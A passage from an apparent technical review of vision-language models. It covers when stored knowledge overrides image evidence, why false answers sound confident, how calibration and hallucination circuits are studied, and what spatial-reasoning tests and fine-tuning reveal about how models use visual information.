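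A coarser intervention had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on VLMBias pairs, changing only the language model, and its accuracy on the images they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. When they replaced only middle layers of the original model with those from the trained copy, accuracy rose to 24.3%. Replacing the final 14 to 20 layers gave the largest gains. So changing how the language model processes the image can correct many of these errors. However, the training pairs came from the same benchmark as the analysed images, so the copy may have partly learned that animals in such images tend to have an odd number of legs.

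### Blue strawberries

When an object's colour in an image differs from its usual colour, models usually report the colour in the image. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact, a collection based on objects with a well-known colour or size. They recoloured 575 objects, so that a strawberry might be blue, and made 877 images that reverse the usual relative size of two objects, such as a fly that is larger than a strawberry. They asked three 7-billion-parameter models either about "this" strawberry or about "most" strawberries. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

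| Question | Image | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of "this" object | ordinary | 82 | 85 | 87 |
| Colour of "this" object | altered | 82 | 84 | 83 |
| Size, "this" question | ordinary | 90 | 98 | 88 |
| Size, "this" question | altered | 82 | 94 | 82 |
| Colour of "most" such objects | ordinary | 84 | 87 | 85 |
| Colour of "most" such objects | altered | 38 | 47 | 43 |

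Changing an object's colour lowered accuracy by at most 4 points on questions about "this" object. Most errors were disagreements about similar shades, such as gold and orange. A model relying on stored knowledge would have called the blue strawberry red.

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to see which colour the models favoured at each layer. They conclude that the models start from stored knowledge and shift to the image in the middle to late layers. LLaVA-NeXT often fits this description when it is shown an altered image and asked about "most" objects. It switched between the stored colour and the image's colour in 58% of cases, more often towards the image than away from it.

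The other two models fit this pattern less well. Qwen2-VL switched in 25% of the colour cases and Janus-Pro in 11%, and Janus-Pro's switches went more often from the image's colour to the usual one. The conclusion also seems to contradict the counting results, where the true number was readable before the usual one took over, but the two studies used different readout methods, and a trained probe can find a count that a logit lens would miss. In both studies, the answer that dominates at the end is the one the model gives. The order in which the two answers become readable is therefore poor evidence for which source of information the model uses first.

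### Why colour and legs come out differently

The choice of models does not explain the contrast. Qwen2-VL-7B named 84% of the altered colours correctly, but its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, counted the legs correctly on only 0.18% of the altered animals. The word "this" in the questions does not explain it either, since VLMBias also asks about "this animal".

The usual answer may be weaker for colour than for a fact such as a dog having four legs. Golovanevsky and colleagues took many of their objects from an older survey, and included an object if at least 30% of people had listed a particular colour as one of its features, which is a low threshold. Strawberries are green before they ripen, and toys and drawings can be any colour.

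*CounterCount* offers some evidence that the strength of the usual answer matters. The models gave the usual number for 73% of the altered bugs but only 9% of the altered images of housing, perhaps because the number of windows or doors varies more between houses than the number of legs does between insects. But insects also have more and thinner legs than most animals, so their legs would be harder to count in any case.

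The size results show that a firm expectation is not enough to make stored knowledge override the image. The objects in each pair differ in real size by a factor of at least 10, so the expectation that a strawberry is larger than a fly should be about as firm as the expectation that a dog has four legs. Yet the models were right about 82% to 94% of the altered images. Guessing between the two objects would score 50%, so this is a weaker result than the same score for colour, but it is still far above the 2% for legs.

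The evidence in the image probably matters more. A strawberry recoloured blue is blue in almost every patch that covers it, and nothing in the image supports "red". A five-legged dog still has four normal legs in view, and only the few patches that cover the fifth leg are evidence against "four".

The differences within VLMBias fit this explanation. The models answered correctly for 18% of the altered logos on shoes but only 0.4% of those on cars, where the logo is much smaller. They did better with the stars on flags (12%) than with the stripes (5%), which are harder to separate because they touch. All of these subjects are well known, so how hard the change is to see seems to matter even when stored knowledge favours a particular answer.

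The two tests also use different backgrounds. Objects in Visual CounterFact stand on a white background, while the animals and logos in VLMBias appear in realistic scenes, and removing the background in VLMBias roughly doubled accuracy. Some of the contrast between colour and counting may therefore come from the background. A cleaner comparison would use two copies of one photograph of a dog, one with the dog recoloured and one with a leg added, and ask the same model about both in the same question format.

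### When the image hides what the model knows

The last row of the Visual CounterFact table shows the opposite fault. A model shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour most strawberries are should answer "red". The three models gave the usual colour only 38% to 47% of the time, even though they had recognised the object well enough to name its colour in the image.

The models could have read the usual colour from the ordinary images, so their scores of 84% to 87% on those images do not show that they retrieved it from stored knowledge. With an altered image, they need stored knowledge to give the usual colour. There is separate evidence that LLaVA-NeXT had this knowledge. Golovanevsky and colleagues chose each false colour from those that LLaVA-NeXT rated unlikely for the object, yet it still failed to give the usual colour for 62% of the altered images.

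Accuracy dropped even more on questions about size. LLaVA-NeXT answered 90% of the questions about "most" objects correctly with ordinary images and 32% with altered ones, and Qwen2-VL fell from 97% to 23%. Guessing between the two objects would have given about 50%, so scores this low mean that the models were reporting the size relation in the image as if it were generally true.

The models may have misinterpreted the question rather than failed to recall the answer. People who ask a VLM about an image usually want to know about that image, so a model trained on such questions may interpret "most strawberries" as the strawberry in the image. The model would then have both the general answer and the answer for that strawberry available, but give the wrong one.

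An intervention supports this reading for many of the errors. Golovanevsky and colleagues ran each altered image once with the "this" question and once with the "most" question, then averaged the difference between the two internal states over the whole collection to get a single steering vector. They added this vector at the last position in several layers. Steering toward stored knowledge corrected 46% to 57% of the colour errors, depending on the model, and steering toward the image corrected 90% to 94%.

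The same vector was used for every object, so it could hardly contain the right colour for each one and must have changed which colour the model took from its own states. This is causal evidence that the usual colour was available in about half of the cases where the model had failed to give it. These figures are probably optimistic, because the vector came from the same collection as the test images and the results are from the layers where it worked best. The vector was less effective for size, correcting 28% to 52% of the errors in the direction of stored knowledge.

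The remaining errors could be failures of recall, in which the image of a strawberry does not activate the fact that strawberries are red. But the question contains the word "strawberry", so the model does not need the image to identify the object. A direct test would be to prompt the model for the same fact twice, once with the subject's name and once with only its picture, using only subjects it can name from the picture. If the model can name a building's architect from the building's name, and can name the building from a photograph, but cannot name the architect from the photograph, then it has recognized the building without recalling what it has stored about it.

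VLMBias includes a rough version of this comparison. Vo and colleagues also tested the images with the subject's name written above each one, such as "Adidas" above a logo with four stripes, and average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%. If the picture alone had already activated all the models' stored knowledge about the subject, adding the name should have had no effect, so the drop suggests that a written name activates this knowledge more strongly than a picture does. But the heading "Adidas" also implies that the logo below it is genuine, and a model might reasonably answer on that basis.

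The results from *CounterCount* suggest the opposite, since removing the subject's name from the question changed almost nothing. Its subjects are mostly common things like rabbits and cars, and a model can probably retrieve their usual number of parts as easily from a picture as from a word. A picture may be a worse cue than a name for less familiar subjects, or for facts that are not visible, such as who designed a building.

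An image could be a poorer cue for recalling facts than a name in the text, because the model first has to work out what the image shows. Golovanevsky and colleagues cite research on language models which found that certain layers work like a memory and add known facts to the vectors for a subject named in the text. If the model identifies a pictured building only after most of those layers, it may be able to name the building but have no later layer that supplies the architect.

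## Why the false description sounds confident, and how the question matters

A VLM that calls a red traffic light green usually does so without any hint of doubt. The model has to write some word, and the text doesn't show how much more probable that word was than the alternatives. A reader therefore can't tell from the sentence whether the evidence inside the model was strong, weak or missing.

### From weak evidence to a firm answer

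The following numbers are invented. A user asks whether there is a lamp in an image that contains none. Suppose that all the influences on the answer add up to a margin, log p(yes) − log p(no). A general tendency to answer "yes" contributes +3, and the visual evidence, which correctly counts against a lamp, contributes −1. The margin is +2, and if "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers,

p(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.88.

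The model answers "yes" with a probability of 0.88 even though the image is evidence against that answer. Without any visual evidence, the margin would be +3 and the probability 0.95, so a model with no information about the lamp would be more confident in "yes" than one with weak evidence for the right answer. Stored knowledge can have the same effect as the tendency to say "yes", for example when it favours four legs for a dog that has five.

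If the image did contain a lamp and the evidence for it were +1, the margin would be +4 and the probability 0.98. The written answer is "yes" for both images, but someone who can read the probabilities could still tell the images apart. If the visual evidence did not affect the margin, both images would get a probability of 0.95, and the probabilities would not distinguish them either.

The wording of the question changes which influences matter. If the user asks "Is this a lamp or a dog?" about a picture of a dog, a tendency to say "yes" favours neither option. With evidence of −1 for "lamp" and +1 for "dog", the margin in favour of "dog" is 2, so the model now assigns the probability of 0.88 to the right answer.

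Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, looked for the place where visual evidence joins the other influences. They asked LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat about objects that were present in 500 photographs. They added noise to the photographs, which lowered the probability of "yes", and then restored one part of the model's original activity at a time. Restoring the attention steps of the middle layers at the last position had a particularly strong effect. Because "yes" was always the right answer, the experiment does not show whether or how evidence that an object is absent reaches that position.

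### What the confidence of an answer measures

A model can express confidence through its wording, through a number it writes when asked how sure it is, or through the probability it gave to its words. The wording is the least informative, since "the light is green" reads the same whether "green" had a probability of 51% or 99%. Explanations do not help much either, because a model can write one to fit any answer. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B said some cows were eating hay, but the correct answer was grains. As they blurred the photograph, the model kept its answer but changed its explanation from claims about the image to the familiar association between cows and hay.

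A model generates a stated confidence of "90%" the same way it generates the word "green", so the number may just be a common reply to requests for a confidence level. Word probabilities are more closely tied to the margin, but averaging them over a long answer can hide one doubtful word. If four words of a five-word sentence have a probability of 0.99 and the colour has 0.55, the average is still 0.90.

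Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence has an error of zero, but its stated confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. The AUC is a better measure for that purpose, and here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

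*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compares stated confidence with average word probability on the same answers. Two VLMs of about 2 billion parameters chose the dish from four options in each of 100 food photographs, which Ferdous degraded in six ways. Qwen2-VL-2B stated an average confidence of 87% to 90% in every condition. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated that model's right answers from its wrong ones.

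| Photographs | Wrong answers, out of about 100 | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, word probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderately low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severely low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

For the undamaged photographs, the AUCs were 0.49 and 0.92, but the model made only one mistake on them, so those figures mean little. The first four rows are better evidence that the word probabilities held information about errors that the stated confidence lacked. In severely low light, neither measure was much use for detecting errors. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while stated confidence stayed at 87% and the average word probability dropped by only 6 points. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely stated a number, and its word probabilities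 predicted its errors less reliably.

In other tests, too, confidence hardly falls when evidence is removed. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with detailed written descriptions. Accuracy fell from 88% to 72%, and the calibration error rose from 0.09 to 0.25. The error rose by about as much as accuracy fell, so if the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have stayed at about 97%.

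Muhamath (2026), in *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, used five steps to remove the evidence needed for an answer. In 92% of the sequences, confidence moved the wrong way at least once. This figure overstates the problem, because a small fluctuation at any one step is enough to count. The rate per step is more informative. It was 43.6%, compared with the 50% expected if confidence had moved up and down at random.

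### Confidence about properties and relations

Naming a dish is closer to detection than to reporting a property or relation, and few calibration studies separate the two. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to separating them, with 462 questions about the properties, presence, number and relations of objects in generated scenes. Wang, Chen and colleagues altered the images and questions, and checked whether the model's uncertainty rose more when an alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one. Across nine VLMs and several uncertainty measures, they found only a weak connection between increases in uncertainty and these new errors. They also warn that some measures may appear to detect uncertainty because they respond to answer length.

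*Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) trained an estimator to predict when a VLM's answer about spatial relations is correct. The VLMs were right only 49% to 54% of the time. The estimator drew 87.4% of its predictive weight from separate geometric checks of the image and 12.7% from the model's own confidence. These shares depend on which other signals the estimator had, so they do not show that the model's confidence was useless by itself. Even with the checks, the system could answer only about 62% of the questions if 60% of its answers were to be correct.

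*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLMs on 3,090 questions, about two thirds of them on counting and spatial relations. How tightly a model's attention clustered in the image was unrelated to whether its answer was right. Agreement between repeated answers was a better guide. When all ten sampled answers agreed, they were right 90.8% of the time. How well output confidence predicted correctness varied between models. On one set of general questions about photographs, its AUC was 0.56 for LLaVA-1.5 but 0.89 for PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL.

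VLMs sometimes give wrong answers with near certainty. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* shows six cases in which three VLMs gave the same kind of wrong answer, such as misreading a colour or denying that a visible object was there, each with a probability above 0.99. Blurring the relevant region barely changed the probabilities, which the paper takes as a sign that the models ignored the image. It measures sensitivity as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-word probabilities before and after the blur, and counts values below 0.05 as insensitive.

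But the index also depends on how confident the model was before the blur. If the blur lowers the margin from 5 to 4, the probability falls from 0.993 to 0.982 and the index is only 0.005. If it lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.5, the same loss of evidence flips the answer and gives an index of 0.12. The image may therefore have contributed to some "insensitive" answers where other influences had already made the model nearly certain. Measuring the change in the margin itself would avoid this problem.

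*VL-Calibration* (2026) reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that most wrong answers with a confidence above 0.40 involved visual properties that were misperceived or did not exist. Fewer followed prior knowledge that contradicted the image. The reviewers saw only what the model wrote, so its internal states may have correctly represented some of the "misperceived" properties. The 0.40 threshold also includes answers that were far from confident.

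Training a model to state better-calibrated confidence does not necessarily make that confidence depend on the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested two Qwen3-VL models trained with the VL-Calibration method. Their calibration error fell, but their stated confidence did not depend any more on their written image descriptions and reasoning. A model could lower its calibration error by learning which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

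### A lamp in 39 images without one

*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reported an experiment much like the invented example. LLaVA-1.5-7B was shown 39 images without a lamp and asked whether there was a lamp in them. It said "yes" every time. It also said "yes" all 39 times when there was a lamp, so its answers contained no information about lamps.

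The author then used the logit lens and the J-lens, a newer method from Anthropic, to rank the model's 32,000 vocabulary entries at the visual tokens. The J-lens estimates which words would become more likely in the output, on average across many inputs, if an internal vector changed slightly. The table gives the median rank of the object's name, where a low number means a strong signal.

| Object | J-lens | Logit lens |
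|---|---|---|
| In the image | 16 | 11 |
| Absent, but named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent and not named | 430 | 3,142 |

Both methods separate the objects in the image from the absent lamp. Naming the lamp in the question made it easier to read at the visual tokens, which was possible only because the question came before the image.

The same images produced very different results when the author asked which of two things was there, "a lamp or a dog". The author asked in both orders, for a total of 78 trials, and the model got 75 right by exact match. The author also accepts "Dalmatian" for a dog, which brings the total to 77. In the one remaining error, the model called a phone a car.

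This is strong evidence that the false "yes" did not come from a failure to see what was in the image, but weaker evidence that the model had registered the lamp's absence. A model only has to detect the dog to choose "dog" over "lamp". The ranks show that the visual tokens gave little support for "lamp", but not that the model had turned this lack of support into evidence for "no".

The author describes the evidence as swamped by a bias towards "yes", but another of the post's results points to a different problem. The model's lean towards "yes" began around layer 13, peaked around layer 20, and was almost the same whether the object was present or absent. If bias were the whole explanation, the lean should be clearly stronger when the object is present, as in the example with margins of +2 and +4. It was not, so removing the bias might leave the model guessing. When answering the yes/no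 question, the model seems to have made little use of evidence that it used well when choosing between two objects.

The post also describes swapping "dog" for "cat" in the model's internal states. The model then described a Dalmatian as a "cat with black and white spots", so the edit changed the kind of animal but left its markings. For a photograph of a parked car, swapping "car" for "plane" produced a description of a plane in the sky with a white car in front of it. Changing one concept was enough to add a false setting that fitted it, which helps to explain why false descriptions can be so fluent.

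The experiment covers one model from 2023, 13 kinds of object and 39 images, and it was published as a forum post rather than a reviewed paper. It also tests only whether an object is present. A model that detects a traffic light may show the same bias when asked whether the light is green, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

*ReactBench* (2026) shows that question format matters for a wider range of questions, including some about altered properties and relations. Models were right on 19% to 28% of short-answer questions, 50% to 65% of multiple-choice questions and 59% to 67% of yes/no questions. Much of this difference comes from guessing. With chance set at zero, the yes/no scores become 18% to 34%, not much better than the short-answer scores, and the multiple-choice scores become 34% to 53%, assuming four options per question. So, as with the lamp, naming the alternatives may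 help more than asking the model to confirm one of them.

The same test included questions meant to mislead models by appealing to common sense. Models unexpectedly scored highest on these questions, with 69% accuracy for relations and 78% for properties. *ReactBench* suggests that the cue may have made the models more careful. A question that brings up the usual answer therefore does not always make models more likely to give it.

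### Components that favour a false "yes"

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched five VLMs for the parts that produce false reports of objects. They asked about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the image. They used activation patching, adding noise to the visual tokens and then restoring the activations of one attention step or small network at a time from the normal run.

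Some components had a larger effect when the model correctly said "no", and others when it falsely said "yes". Liu and colleagues call the first group the visual grounding pathway and the second the hallucination pathway. Together, the two pathways had 26 to 48 components in each model. Those in the grounding pathway were mostly in the middle and later layers, while those in the hallucination pathway clustered in the early layers and near the two ends of the network.

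Weakening the hallucination pathway, usually to a quarter or half of its normal output, cut false "yes" answers by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. Weakening the same number of random components did not help, and switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance. The components therefore have a specific causal effect on the answer.

The accuracy figures can also be used to check what kind of effect it was. If half of the questions were about objects that were present, as in the set used to choose the settings, then each model's accuracy and rate of false "yes" answers determine the share of present objects it missed. The last two columns are calculated this way, and all figures are percentages.

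| Model | False "yes", before | False "yes", after | Missed objects, before | Missed objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 | 4.0 | 15 | 22 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 5.0 | 3.0 | 18 | 20 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 | 4.4 | 12 | 26 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 | 5.6 | 8 | 22 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 | 9.0 | 9 | 15 |

In every model, missed objects rose by at least as much as false "yes" answers fell. The intervention mostly made the models more reluctant to say "yes", as reducing the +3 in the invented example would, and there is little sign that it helped them use the image better.

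Liu and colleagues also found that, when the model was wrong, restoring the grounding components pushed it towards the false "yes". They conclude that influences from outside the image had taken over these components. But restoring part of the normal run will tend to move the answer towards the one the model gave in that run. In these cases that answer was "yes", so the reversal may be due as much to the method as to the model.

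Without further adjustment, the same intervention reduced false answers to questions about relations by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. False answers about properties fell by 23% in Llama-3.2-Vision and 17% in InternVL3-8B, and hardly changed or rose slightly in the other three. The paper's summary, that the intervention transfers to relations but not to properties, is too simple, because in Llama-3.2-Vision false answers fell by more percentage points for properties (9.5) than for relations (6.5).

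Liu and colleagues suggest that false relations, like false objects, come mainly from expectations about what goes together, while false properties may come from imprecise visual features. The suggestion about properties fits poorly with Veikherman and colleagues' finding that the right property was usually readable when two other VLMs got it wrong. Property errors could instead occur because the model leaves evidence unused for a different reason, or because it leans towards "yes" too strongly for this intervention to reverse.

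The right answer to every one of these transfer questions was "no", so a general reluctance to say "yes" could also produce some of the gains. That reluctance alone would not explain why answers about properties improved less. This difference is some evidence that errors about properties have partly separate causes, so a fix for invented objects may not also correct colours. Repeating the search for components on property errors would test this more directly.

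### Right answers that survive the blur

Yes/no questions can make a model appear to lack evidence that it has. Benchmarks can also hide the gap by giving credit for answers that do not depend on the details they are supposed to test. Zhou and colleagues looked for such answers from three VLMs on twelve benchmarks. They blurred each image in seven increasingly strong steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable, and counted an answer as persistent only if it stayed the same at every step. This rules out many lucky matches, because a model guessing at random on a yes/no question would match its first answer at all seven steps less than 1% of the time.

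On average, 32% of answers persisted for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% for the 7B version and 48% for LLaVA-1.6-7B. About half persisted on RePOPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether objects are present. The strongest blur reduced overall accuracy on RePOPE from 92.7% to 56.8%, but 93.3% of the persistent answers were correct.

The persistence of about half of the original answers shows that the removed detail was unnecessary for giving them, but the model may still have used that detail when it was there. Suppose that a model uses the detail in every clear image and answers "no" to every blurred one. All its original "no" answers, about half of the total, would persist, and they would be as accurate as before because they came from the clear images. Overall accuracy would fall to the share of questions whose right answer is "no". This is close to the pattern on RePOPE.

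The implication for benchmarks is better supported. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues covered a quarter, then half, then three quarters of each image with grey squares. Multiplying the share of answers that never changed by the accuracy of those answers gives the share of questions that a model kept answering correctly as more of the image was covered.

| Model | Correct on full images | Correct and unchanged under all masks | Share of correct answers |
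|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65.0% | 35.8% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.1% | 40.9% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.7% | 37.4% | 68% |

More than half of each model's correct answers would have been the same with three quarters of the image missing. Some of these answers were legitimate, since the visible quarter may have contained the evidence. The text-only control, in which 34% to 38% of answers were correct, suggests that others needed no image, though that figure includes lucky guesses.

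Removing colour from the images had even less effect, lowering the three models' accuracy by 3 to 4 points over 42,078 questions. Few of those questions can have depended on colour, so a model that often called red lights green could still score almost as well on these benchmarks as one that never did.

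## Whether stronger models and further training close the gap

Many correct answers on ordinary benchmarks do not depend on an object's colour or position, so a newer model's higher score is weak evidence that it represents or uses more facts about objects. Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026), in *Sophon*, built a test in which a model can rely on little besides colour and position. Each image shows a cloud of 30 to 60 blue points and a red copy of it, on a plain background with grid lines. In most images, a program has shifted, rotated or resized the red copy. There are no objects to recognise, so a model cannot answer from stored knowledge about them.

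The questions are of four types:

- alignment: whether the red and blue points line up
- direction: which way the red points should move to line up with the blue ones, e.g., left or right
- comparison: in which of two images the points line up better
- amount: how many degrees the red points have turned, or by what factor they have grown or shrunk

The points lie on a line, an x–y grid, or a polar grid, where each point has a distance and an angle from the centre.

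### Scores without objects

Open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 47% to 52% of the alignment, direction and comparison questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 77%, GPT-5.4 81% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83%, though these models were no longer the newest when the paper came out in November 2026. Grok 4.20, another leading model, scored 50% because it gave the same answer nearly every time. For example, it answered "yes" to at least 97% of the alignment questions. Thirty people scored 71% on questions about direction on the polar grid and 84% to 94% on the other seven groups of questions.

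The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the x–y grid, where guessing would give about 50%. The last column is for a copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that Gazak and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples of the task.

| Change and question | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | The same, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift: aligned? | 89 | 93 | 97 | 63 | 98 |
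| Sideways shift: left or right? | 87 | 80 | 82 | 49 | 59 |
| Vertical shift: aligned? | 95 | 91 | 100 | 72 | 100 |
| Vertical shift: up or down? | 85 | 93 | 86 | 53 | 48 |
| Rotation: aligned? | 85 | 93 | 93 | 52 | 100 |
| Rotation: clockwise or counterclockwise? | 52 | 47 | 46 | 49 | 51 |

The three frontier models nearly always detected that a rotation had put the points out of line, but they could only guess which way to turn them back. People may find this hard too. They did worst on the group of changes that includes rotation on the polar grid, though the human scores don't separate rotation from the other changes. Their angle estimates correlated at 0.69 with the true angle on the polar grid but only 0.20 on the x–y grid, with 30 answers for each.

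Gazak and colleagues conclude that size alone does not close the gap, because a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL averaged only 55%. But this model was much better than the smaller one at choosing between left and right (82% correct, compared with 49%) and between up and down (82%, compared with 53%). It was still at chance on rotation.

Removing the objects isolates the relation, but it also limits what we can infer from the scores about ordinary scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 94% on part of What'sUp, a test of spatial relations in photographs. Gazak and colleagues argue that models can solve such tests from knowledge of objects and typical layouts, but this is unlikely to explain the 94%, since What'sUp shows the same objects in every arrangement. The difference more likely arises because a cup and a plate are separate things with names, while the point clouds overlap and the model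 has to work out which red point belongs to which blue one. A model could therefore fail on the point clouds and still relate cups to plates reliably.

### Where the open models lose the direction

Linear probes on five image encoders identified the direction of the change with 83% to 85% accuracy at each encoder's best layer. They were 97% to 100% accurate for shifts and changes in size, but only 57% to 78% accurate for rotation. The encoders therefore contain clear information about shifts, even though the open models answered questions about shifts no better than chance. For rotation, the encoders may partly fail to represent the change.

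Gazak and colleagues then probed the position in the language model where the answer forms. In four open models, the probes distinguished left from right with 80% to 86% accuracy at the last layer and almost as well at earlier layers. Removing the words "left" and "right" from the prompt changed the accuracy by less than 3 points. Under the logit lens, though, the models' choice between the two words was at chance in every layer. This is strong evidence that, for left and right, the relation could be decoded where the answer forms but did not determine the answer.

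A text-only control is less convincing. When Gazak and colleagues replaced the image with a list of the points' coordinates, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy for points on a line rose from 47% to 89% on alignment and from 41% to 85% on direction. They infer that the language model can do the necessary comparison. But the lists were sorted by position, and a shift does not change the order of points on a line, so the model could answer by comparing only the first number in each list. If the blue list starts with 0.12 and the red list with 0.22, the red points have to move left. The control therefore shows that the model can interpret the question and compare two numbers, but not that it can compare two clouds of points.

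Gazak and colleagues also had models describe the image before answering. Opus 4.6's descriptions contained the correct direction word 84% of the time, and its answers disagreed with a third of those descriptions. The researchers treat these disagreements as contradictions, but some may not be. If the red points lie to the right of the blue ones, an accurate description may contain the word "right" even when the correct answer is "left". A description that mentions both directions would also count as containing the correct word.

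### Training one group of layers at a time

To find out which part of a model has to change, Gazak and colleagues trained different parts separately, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves each weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA.

They used a rank of 32, so B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA trains 2 × 32 × 4,096 ≈ 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

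They divided each language model into its last five layers and all the layers before them, and measured how much of the possible gain each group achieved:

share of the gain = (accuracy after training the group − original accuracy) / (accuracy after training the whole language model − original accuracy).

In three of the four models, training only the early and middle layers achieved 96% to 102% of the gain from training the whole language model. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-VL, it produced higher accuracy than training the whole language model (71% compared with 65%). Training only the last five layers achieved between −3% and 17% of the gain. Training only the image encoder left three of the four models at their original accuracy. When Gazak and colleagues trained everything together and then removed the changes to the encoder, accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points. Probes on the encoder gave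 almost the same results before and after training on 1,000 examples, although the models' accuracy rose by 25 to 35 points.

In the smaller language models, this compares training 23 earlier layers with training only the last 5. Training five layers from the middle would be a fairer comparison. It is also puzzling that training the last five failed. If a linear probe can read left and right from the last layer, a small change near the end should be enough to pass that information to the answer, since the probe is itself such a change. Perhaps 1,000 examples spread over several kinds of question were too few to learn this change, while the probe had only one distinction to learn. The improvement came from changing how the earlier layers processed the visual information.

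In the Sophon models, the direction that a probe used to tell left from right was 81 to 88 degrees away from the direction that separates the two words in the output matrix. The angle stayed that large after training, when some of the models chose the correct word 94% to 98% of the time. A near-right angle between the two directions is therefore not enough to explain a wrong answer. This bears on the claim by El-Shangiti and colleagues that models miscount because the true count and the answer lie along different directions.

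### Using an old fact or learning a new skill

Gazak and colleagues conclude that training teaches the models to use what they already perceive when they answer. The unchanged encoder supports this conclusion, but what the models learned was narrow. After training only on the x–y grid, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93% on that grid, but its score on the polar grid only went from 51% to 52%, and it answered polar questions with directions from the x–y grid. Training it on the polar grid raised its x–y accuracy from 55% to 78%. Two other models trained on the x–y grid improved by 9 and 13 points on the polar grid.

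The skill also depended on colour. The trained models scored 11 to 30 points lower with unfamiliar colours, and three of the four scored 17 to 26 points lower when red and blue swapped roles. Changing the shape of the markers mostly made little difference. On BLINK, a test that uses photographs, training raised Qwen's score from 89% to 93%, or about six more correct answers out of 143.

The trained model in the table had mostly learned to detect misalignment. Across all three coordinate systems, its average rose from 57% to 97% on alignment and from 52% to 90% on comparisons, but only from 51% to 64% on direction. In the separate runs for the layer experiment, the other three models learned the directions of shifts and changes of size. Even after 1,000 training examples about rotation alone, Qwen still scored 51% on the direction of rotation.

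So the information about shifts was present before training, and training taught the models to turn it into particular words for particular colours and grids. Training is better described as adding a narrow skill that uses existing information than as releasing a general ability to report relations. Like a probe, a fine-tuned model may also learn to compute a relation from the positions of the points, even if the original model never did. The same caution applies to the copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on edited animals.

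The type of training also matters. For example, training dual encoders on captions that state relations did not teach them to tell left from right, but training a VLM to point at objects one at a time helped it count.

### Learning from rewards

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model uses visual facts better after learning to do something else, which fine-tuning on the test's own questions cannot show. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards for success. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately in four environments, each with its own task: crossing a frozen lake with holes, combining two playing cards to make 12, pushing boxes onto targets, and finding objects in a simulated home. The model's success rate at crossing the lake rose from 16% to 78%.

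Zhang and colleagues also periodically asked the model questions about still images, such as how many holes there were. The model was not rewarded for answering them, but its accuracy rose by up to about 11 points. A copy trained to imitate 2,400 expert runs in each environment did not improve on these questions.

Probes on the image encoder recovered the number of holes in the lake with 66% to 69% accuracy throughout training. Probe accuracy rose from 81% to 92% in the middle of the language model and from 81% to 86% in the last layer. The box puzzles showed the same pattern with lower accuracy.

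The title is right only if perception happens in the image encoder alone. Training made the number of holes easier to read inside the language model, so it improved the model's representation of the count as well as its use of the count.

The evidence about attention is weaker. Training increased the average attention to a visual token by about 5%, from 0.340 to 0.358 times the average across all tokens. To test whether attention matters, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount to the attention scores of all visual tokens in the later half of the untrained model's layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on holes, from 82.2% to 83.3% on cards, from 25.0% to 27.9% on boxes and from 78.8% to 80.5% on household objects. When they raised attention to the text instead, accuracy fell in three environments and did not change in the fourth. These results are what one would expect if attention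 to the image matters, but the gain on holes is only nine more correct answers on 180 test images, and the gain on boxes is four on 140.

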